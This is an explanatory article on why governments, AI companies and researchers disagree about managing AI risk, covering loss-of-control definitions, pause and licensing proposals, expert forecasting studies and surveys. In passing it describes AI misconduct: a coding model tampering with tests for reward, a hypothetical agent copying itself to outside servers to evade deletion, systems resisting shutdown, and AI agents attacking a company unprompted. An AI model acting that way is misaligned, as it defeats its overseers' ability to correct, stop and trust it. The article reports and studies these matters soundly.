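# Why governments, companies and researchers still disagree about managing AI risk

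## What is the disagreement about?

AI risk management means identifying, measuring and reducing the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) systems might cause, and deciding which of the remaining risks to accept. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology is and how far to restrain it. Some want to halt the development of more powerful systems. Others want binding laws with penalties, and still others would rely on existing law and the companies' own promises until people understand the harms better.

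Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, interpret images and do many other tasks, whereas older systems usually did one. Developers build such a model by running a very large amount of data through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the connections between them when the output is wrong. No one writes the resulting behaviour by hand. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost keeps the number of developers small. The American ones include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI.

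Managing the risks of these models involves working out in advance how a system could do harm, testing it for dangerous abilities, and reporting incidents after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the traditional summary as identify, analyse and mitigate. That summary leaves out deciding whether to go ahead despite the remaining risk, which is the step that causes most of the disagreement.

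### Alignment, loss of control and existential risk

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) defines alignment as the practice of ensuring that models' actions match human values and intentions. Alignment is difficult for at least two reasons, which *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes. First, developers train a model with a reward signal, a score for how well it did, and the score usually fails to capture everything they wanted. A programming model that earns reward whenever its code passes the tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Second, the training data never covers every situation, so a model may behave well in training and pursue something undesirable in unfamiliar circumstances.

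Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A badly aligned system that people can still switch off is a defective product. Official definitions vary in how much they require. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The international report requires more. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses that report's wording, under which systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

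Suppose that an AI agent (a system that acts with limited human oversight) copies itself to outside servers, and engineers need two days to find and delete the copies. This is arguably a loss of control under the European wording, but probably not under the international report's wording. Two well-informed people who agree on every fact could therefore disagree about whether a loss of control has happened yet.

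People can also lose control without a machine seizing power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption alone can cause this, even if no AI gains control. In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues describe another route, in which companies, governments and militaries hand decisions to AI systems and reduce human checking because they would otherwise lose out to rivals that do so.

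Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It overlaps with loss of control, but neither implies the other. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that some irreversible losses of control would leave people alive in a worse world. A person could also cause an existential catastrophe by using a perfectly controlled model to design a pandemic pathogen.

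### The harms in dispute

Misuse is the best-documented group of harms. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and both criminals and state-associated groups use it in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues report all this in the international report, where they group accidents and loss of control together as malfunctions. The milder malfunctions include fabricated facts, faulty code and bad advice. Malfunctions in AI agents are riskier because a person has less chance to step in before an error does damage.

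Some economists expect new jobs to replace the ones that AI takes over, while others argue that widespread automation could sharply reduce employment and wages. The international report, using evidence published before December 2025, found no effect on overall employment but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Two people can both talk about "AI risk" and mean almost entirely different lists of risks. Discrimination, for example, is on some lists but not others. Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2024 that discrimination by algorithms was already evident, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* names biased outputs, which worsen inequality, among the risks of frontier AI. But the 2026 international report leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition covered.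 The newer edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of capability, partly because other bodies, including a United Nations panel, look at the broader effects.

Another concern is concentration of power. The *Science* paper warns that AI in the hands of a few powerful actors could entrench global inequities and make automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance easier. Some remedies for misuse, such as limiting frontier development to a handful of approved companies, could make this concentration worse.

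### Three separate questions

People often conflate three questions: how large the risk is, who should manage it, and how. Someone who says "AI is dangerous, so pause it" goes straight from the first question to the third, and someone who replies that a pause would never work hasn't addressed whether the danger is real.

Two engineers might both put the chance of losing control of AI in the next twenty years at one in ten and still disagree about policy. One wants a pause because she believes safety research needs years it will not otherwise get. The other prefers a licensing law because he expects a pause in one country to let less careful developers abroad take the lead. More evidence about the size of the risk would not obviously resolve their disagreement, since they already give the same estimate.

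Even people who favour slowing down disagree about who should manage the risk. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is fit for release, and would have competitors test one another's models. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, and probably funded by the industry. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said on social media that control must not rest with "a handful of entities" and should extend across countries and fields, including academia. All three had expressed concern about safety. Huamani collected these statements in a single week of September 2026.

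### Pause, strict regulation and wait-and-see

A pause is a halt to training or releasing more capable models, either for a fixed time or until developers meet a safety condition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in a September 2026 bill that would stop development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had issued safety rules. The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Its definition of superintelligence covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

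Six days later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Donald Trump had signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the official term. The administration's name for the whole technology is now almost the same as the bill's name for its most extreme form.

Strict regulation means binding rules with penalties, such as licensing, mandatory testing or a power to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff currently supports this approach. His MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the Act with two other proposals.

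The 2024 *Science* paper shows how such a regime might work. It centres on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. Developers would bear the burden of making that case, as aircraft and medical-device makers do. Governments would set the limits, employ experts and auditors to check the argument, and hold developers liable if their claims later proved false. External auditors would have on-site access from the start of a model's development. For exceptionally capable systems, the state would need to be ready to license development, restrict what the systems may do on their own, and halt work in response to worrying abilities. Bengio and colleagues wanted these requirements to tighten automatically when AI reached set milestones and to relax if progress slowed, so that people with different forecasts could accept the same law.

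Wait-and-see means relying on existing law, voluntary commitments and market pressure until people understand the harms better. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, takes this view and says that market forces already do what is needed without new laws or regulations. The approach can still include new safeguards. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump described the accord as "morally binding". The accord says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

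Pacing is a middle option between a pause and wait-and-see. It means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supports pacing and expects progress under it to stay rapid, though slower than it could be.

Pacing can be voluntary or compulsory. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models gain capability. The positions therefore differ on how much to slow development and whether to require it by law. A proposal can also combine positions, like the Sanders–Casar bill, which would impose a pause and then a licensing system.

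### Divisions inside each group

There is disagreement within each of the three groups. Inside the US administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) contrasts them with the technology investor David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who worry that a slowdown or new rules would reduce the competition that frontier companies face. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Meanwhile, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of the same companies.

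Among the companies, Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, want a coordinated pace of development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects a coordinated slowdown and says that each company has the responsibility and the incentive to make its own models safe. But Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang all signed the September accord, and OpenAI's president signed for his company, which shows that they agree on a minimum. Amodei said the same day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

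Employers and staff also disagree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, backed the Sanders–Casar bill and said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Hassabis, who chairs the company, wants a standards body.

Researchers also disagree, including those who take extreme risks seriously. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the *Science* paper, called for strict government regulation instead of voluntary industry codes (University of Oxford, 2024). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, goes further and supports the superintelligence ban. The contributors to the international report acknowledge that they disagree on some points, and the report recommends no policy.

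### From May 2024 to December 2026

The *Science* paper had 25 authors and called itself a consensus paper, but its abstract said there was no consensus about how exactly extreme risks arise or how to manage them. In May 2024 its remedies were mostly proposals, and the government measures it reviewed often relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. By early December 2026 several of those remedies had been written into company policies or draft laws. The paper had asked companies to say in advance which safety measures they would take if a model showed a particular dangerous ability, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage such risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access. A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety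 auditors by 31 December, and the three proposals before Congress would each create a regulator with power to block dangerous models. But none of the three is law, and they conflict on basic points. The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test the models, while the other two rely on independent organisations, and one of those two sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider the new proposals an immensely positive sign. The proposals are also evidence that people who accept the need for a law can still disagree about most of its contents, and Huang and others still see no need for one.

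### Explanations for the lasting division

Participants and observers explain the persistence of the disagreement in nine ways, several of which could be true at once:

- People hold different forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and when.
- The evidence is ambiguous, so the same test or incident supports more than one reading.
- People who accept the same facts weigh the costs differently, some fearing needless restriction more and others fearing irreversible harm.
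- AI progress is so fast that the subject of an agreement changes before anyone can reach it.
- Legislatures and regulators work slowly and offer opponents many chances to stop a proposal.
- Governments have different national interests, and some treat leadership in AI as a matter of security.
- A company or country that slows down alone may simply lose ground to its competitors.
- Large sums of money depend on the outcome, and each side distrusts the other's motives.
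- The public has a limited understanding of the technology and so gives politicians an unclear instruction.

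## Do experts disagree about facts, forecasts or values?

People who disagree about AI risk may expect different futures, or they may expect the same future but want different things from it. The distinction matters because evidence can correct a forecast but does much less to change what a person wants. Researchers have used a forecasting exercise, two surveys and an analysis of podcast interviews to study which kind of disagreement is more common among experts.

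A simple split between facts and values is too coarse for this purpose. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, divide the premises of an argument into five types:

- A factual premise describes how things are or were, such as "chatbots add little to what a bioweapons designer could find in a library".
- A forecast describes what will happen, without explaining why: "superintelligence will arrive gradually".
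- A causal premise links one thing to another: "gradual progress lets engineers add safeguards as they go".
- A definitional premise fixes what a word or category covers, such as whether a bond with a chatbot counts as a relationship.
- An evaluative premise calls something good or bad: "human company is better than a machine's".

Better data can settle a factual dispute, and many forecasts will eventually prove right or wrong. Causal disputes need research that tests one mechanism against another. People who define a term differently may only need to explain what they mean by it, but a conflict over values requires negotiation, or someone to restate the issue in terms the other side cares about.

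### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 0.38%. The two groups worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither changed the other's forecasts much. Some readers of the results suspected the participants had spent too little time on the arguments or had not understood them.

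Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested that suspicion in a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

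For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years keeps either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of existential risk, since it excludes a permanent global dictatorship with a working economy.

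| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small changes in the medians had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

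Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap either. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants listed much the same sceptical arguments as the sceptics themselves did: killing every human is hard, many things would have to go wrong together, and the case for catastrophe is mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the concerned group's arguments about as accurately. Some participants still complained that the other group had misread them, and someone who can summarise an argument may not fully understand it. But if a few more hours of explanation were enough to settle the disagreement, eight weeks should have changed participants' views more than it did.

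### Why the best short-term question would settle so little

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger issue. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030.

One of the best questions was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the two groups' estimates would still be more than twenty percentage points apart.

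The small effect also has a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she now puts the risk at 0.1%, she cannot also believe that she has more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because those cases alone would bring her average above 0.1%. A consistent forecaster who starts near zero must therefore expect to stay there. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of participants, one from each group, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

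The figure is an average over outcomes, and the sceptics considered the alarming outcome very unlikely. The researchers also did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, so several bad events together might close more of the gap than the answers to any single question suggest. In 2030, most of the period in which the catastrophe could happen would still lie ahead.

The groups would also change their estimates in response to different events. If a panel chosen by the concerned side agreed by 2030 that someone had found a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant would cut the risk to 2%, and the median sceptic would leave it at 0.1%. The sceptics gave more weight to whether anyone was likely to develop technology capable of killing everyone, or whether an AI system had influenced an election on its own. Each group found it most informative to know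 whether people like themselves had changed their minds. A US requirement to test AI models, which many policy advocates want, would not have changed either group's median estimate.

The two groups agreed on more than you would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). They differed enormously on what would happen next, and when. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Both groups saw a substantial chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, meaning extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being (a median of 40% for concerned participants and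 30% for sceptics).

So the disagreement is largely about forecasts, especially about timing, but the two groups based their forecasts on different starting points. The sceptics tended to begin from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the fate of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. These are differences over which comparisons and kinds of reasoning deserve trust, and they do not fit neatly into any of the five types. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no separate place for disputes about what counts as good grounds for a belief.

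### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Most of the questions that the 22 participants answered will not resolve until 2030, but some questions from the original tournament have already resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers 38 resolved questions out of 172, answered by 169 experts and superforecasters.

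Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But the concerned side did not always expect faster progress. In the eight-week project, the median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 and the median concerned participant gave 10%, both of which now look much too low.

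The data give only limited support to the idea that the people who expected more from AI are also better guides to its dangers. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were far too hopeful about green technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, so the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly served them well on most subjects but badly on AI. The Institute found no meaningful correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

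The results therefore weaken the sceptics' timetable more than their overall position. They had already accepted that AI would probably surpass people at most thinking tasks this century, but they doubted that it would develop the goal of killing everyone and succeed. Winning a mathematics medal is little evidence about either.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Most AI researchers have never spent 80 hours on arguments about catastrophe, so much of the doubt outside these small groups could still come from not knowing the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

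Many of them did not know the vocabulary of the safety field. One of its central ideas is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%, and for the alignment problem itself it was 33%. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

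The answers clustered around two views of AI. Some respondents saw it as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be turned off if it misbehaves. Others saw future systems as agents that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Respondents who knew the safety concepts were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

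Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The correlation between familiarity and concern fits that explanation, but it also fits others. People who are already worried have more reason to read the literature, so concern could lead to familiarity. A third factor could also produce both. Safety researchers, for example, use terms from this research at work, and many presumably chose the work because the risk seemed serious to them. They strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, while industry respondents averaged 3.57. In a sample of this size, a few such researchers can create a correlation.

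The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23. One answer therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation).

Field included one test that could have shown cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random: a piece by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, a vivid scenario of near-future AI, an older warning about other technologies, or, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. Respondents rated their agreement with the same statements before and after reading. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to establish that the reading had any effect. Reading for less than five minutes is a weak test of how real knowledge would change people's views, and only 87 people got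 past this stage. The sceptical forecasters were given much more argument, and their estimates moved by two hundredths of a percentage point.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about a tenth replied. If people interested in safety were more likely to reply, the wider profession could be even less familiar with safety concepts than the respondents were. However, the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could attribute their concern to a lack of technical knowledge.

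More information might also fail to help because "AI will remain a tool" is partly a claim about what AI is. The warning that "it may resist being switched off" will sound like a description of a bug to someone who thinks of AI as software, but like a prediction about motives to someone who thinks of it as an agent.

### Where opposing arguments part ways

Koçak and colleagues looked for points of conflict in arguments people had already made in public. They used nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, executives and others. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about AI's effects and broke it down into conclusions and premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and made the final decision at each step.

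The models then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and checked whether the same person could hold both. On existential risk, they classified 7,526 of 9,182 pairs as incompatible. Within those pairs, the models searched for divergences, which are incompatible claims about the same point. A divergence is derivative if it would disappear once the two speakers settled another one, and a root otherwise.

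The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy make very different forecasts. LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, according to Field. In an interview, LeCun argued that machines will become more intelligent step by step, reaching the level of a cat before that of a person, so engineers can add guardrails along the way. He said that decades of refinement made turbojets both better and safer, though nobody began with a general theory of turbojet safety. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, while the system kept modifying itself.

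The models found seven divergences between the two men and classed three as roots:

- A forecast: will AI's abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace?
- A causal claim: if some AI systems go rogue, can well-behaved ones stop them and make the damage recoverable?
- A factual claim: does the historical pattern, in which people develop countermeasures to each new technology, apply to a risk that allows no second chance?

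The other four disagreements depend on the forecast of how AI will develop. They concern whether step-by-step guardrails can work, whether anyone can guarantee that AI will obey, whether improving a system makes it easier to control, and whether the turbojet or the perpetual motion machine is the better comparison. If LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on the forecast, they should largely agree on these questions too.

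The label on the third root is debatable. Yampolskiy argues that AI is unlike earlier technologies. He can hold this view without disputing anything about their history, and historical records cannot show whether he is right. His claim that there is no second chance appears in both the second and third roots, so the two may not be fully independent.

Across the whole debate on existential risk, 40.1% of roots were causal claims, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were facts, 11.1% were values and about 4% were definitions. Factual claims were much more common in the arguments themselves, at 38.6% of the premises. So speakers on both sides cite many facts but clash over them much less often than chance would predict. Koçak and colleagues ran the same analysis on AI's effects on jobs and on human relationships.

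| Source of conflict | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

(The companionship figure for values is a share of all divergences, not only roots.)

The dispute about jobs is mostly about whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier machines, which destroyed many jobs and led to many new ones. Optimists expect that it will. Pessimists reply that AI can take over thinking itself, which leaves displaced workers with fewer kinds of work to move into. Values can still matter in a particular exchange. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed on four underlying questions. Two were about cause and effect, namely whether the gains will spread and whether displacement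 will correct itself without government action. The other two were about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent help for those it harms.

Disagreements about AI companionship are more often about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversation with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the improvements she reported but thought contact with real people was preferable, and more measurements of loneliness would not resolve his objection. Causal claims were still the largest category in this debate, but values and definitions caused more conflict than their share of the premises would predict. That excess was not statistically significant, and the sample was small (36 optimistic conclusions and 29 pessimistic ones).

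### Agreement about danger and disagreement about duty

Forecasts and causal claims concern what AI will do, but managing risk also requires deciding who should act. On that question, one large survey of specialists found a different kind of disagreement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. There were three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them.

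The experts rated 24 risks, each covering only those within their expertise. They judged how severe the harm might be by 2030, who was most vulnerable, and who was responsible for dealing with it. They rated vulnerability and responsibility on five-point scales, for which Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus only if at least 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly.

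The experts agreed on a lot, even by that demanding standard. For most risks, they rated users and the affected public among the most vulnerable and gave developers of general-purpose models a high degree of responsibility. They also rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly responsible. They agreed most at the extremes, reaching consensus 81% of the time when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable".

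The experts disagreed about which risks were most concerning. Each could name three top concerns, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. On severity, they differed most over how likely the worst outcomes were. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not comparable with the forecasters' estimates of extinction or permanent collapse.

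Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to what. They regard disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, meaning that it concerns what people ought to do. Suppose trading agents built by several firms, all running on computers rented from one cloud company, interact in a way nobody foresaw and crash a market. Two experts could agree on every detail of what happened, yet one might hold the cloud company partly responsible because the agents could not have run without it, while the other blames only the firms that built and deployed them. Investigating the crash further would not settle their disagreement, which is about how much weight to give distant causes and where the law should place liability.

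The ratings don't show how much of the disagreement was moral, however. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's obligation to deal with a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. The experts gave one rating for all three, although ability and causal influence are at least partly matters of fact.

The severity ratings also depended partly on values, although they look like forecasts. A single scale covered deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, and its top level included both a million deaths and irreversible authoritarian rule. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such rule might belong at the same level as a much higher death toll. An expert who cares more about political freedom could therefore rate the same expected future as more severe.

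The panel's members specialised in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America, so they weren't a cross-section of AI researchers either. People who choose to work on a risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do, so the high estimates of catastrophe may partly reflect who took part.

### Do values really matter so little?

Koçak and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what will happen and how the world works, and that values are not the largest source of conflict in any of the three debates. Their conclusion is persuasive for arguments about existential risk on one podcast, but there are several reasons not to extend it to the wider dispute over policy.

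One is how people were chosen. Fridman selects his guests, and his programme leans towards science and technology. Rosenberg and colleagues selected participants who seemed collaborative and could explain their views clearly. People who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms have little reason to spend eight weeks forecasting its likelihood.

The podcast method also leaves out differences of emphasis, some of which are differences of value. The economist Paul Krugman argued that automation is no worse a threat than earlier economic shifts. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that talk about aligning very advanced AI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The models found no specific conflict between them, because Krugman was discussing the scale of job losses and Ng was discussing which problems deserve attention. But one of the main disputes in AI policy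 is about which problems deserve attention.

Two doctoral students checked the arguments that language models had extracted from 30 summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found none invented. An earlier version did less well, with at least one student only partly satisfied with 11 of 109. The students did not check the summaries themselves, which models had also written. The percentages also depend on later decisions about whether a clash was causal or evaluative, and whether it was a root. Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another on those decisions, which is some reassurance, though models can make the same mistake.

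The most obvious objection is that people leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises by identifying what an argument needs in order to make sense. It classed 42.5% of the evaluative premises as implicit, so silence did not automatically count as agreement. The same method found plenty of conflict over values in the companionship debate, which supports their reply.

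But the method can recover only the premises an argument needs. Koçak and colleagues write that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, which is surely true. Yet the models found no evaluative premise, stated or implied, in either man's argument. An argument about whether people can control AI doesn't need one. The two might differ greatly over how much medical progress or economic growth is worth giving up to avoid a small chance of extinction, and the analysis would not detect it.

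Their second reply is that the forecasting project gave participants eight weeks to reveal unstated values, and the results still pointed to forecasts and causal beliefs. This is weaker than it looks, because the participants were estimating a probability. A person's values should not affect their estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, even if they affect what that person would do about it. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask the two groups to agree on a policy. One sceptic nevertheless wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. The median estimates for a disaster on that scale before 2100 were 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned, so for this participant most of the gap that the project set out to explain should make no difference to what governments do.

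## Why has new evidence not settled the matter?

Eight weeks of argument barely changed the forecasts of the people Rosenberg and colleagues brought together. Plenty of new evidence has appeared since then. Two international panels have reviewed the science, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents attacked a company without any person telling them to. People still disagree about the danger, partly because evidence about AI tends to arrive late and partly because the same evidence can reasonably affect two people differently.

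### Evidence that may arrive too late

Governments need evidence to write sensible rules for AI, but by the time they have it, the rules may come too late to help. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. The international safety report also uses the term, and warns that acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

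Governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned the international report. The UN, the European Union, 29 countries and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, each nominated an adviser, but Bengio and colleagues had full control over the content. The UN General Assembly set up its own standing panel in 2025. Its 40 members come from countries including the United States, China and Russia but serve as individuals. Their task is to record where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. Bengio leads the international report and co-chairs the UN panel, which often cites that report, so agreement between the two counts for less than agreement between two unconnected teams would.

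The UN panel's members agreed that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. They wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but did not estimate how likely this is. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried researcher who puts it at 20% could both accept that wording, which probably made it easier for 40 people to agree on it, though none of them had to endorse every point.

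The panel could not draw confident conclusions on several important subjects, even though the UN secretary-general welcomed its report with the words that UN News used as a headline, *‘The science is here’* (2026). It could not say how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, how AI will affect employment, or whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across the economy. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence about how well they work. Someone who is convinced that AI is dangerous and someone who opposes a particular law therefore both have little data on whether that law would help.

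### How correct reasoning can widen a gap

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 50%. Then something happens that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each should multiply their odds by three. The sceptic's odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, which is about 3%. The worried person's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, which is 75%. The gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to 72, although both reasoned correctly and agreed on how strong the evidence was.

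More evidence of the same strength widens the gap again before it starts to close it:

| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| 1 | 3% | 75% | 72 |
| 2 | 8% | 90% | 82 |
| 4 | 45% | 99% | 54 |
| 6 | 88% | 99.9% | 12 |

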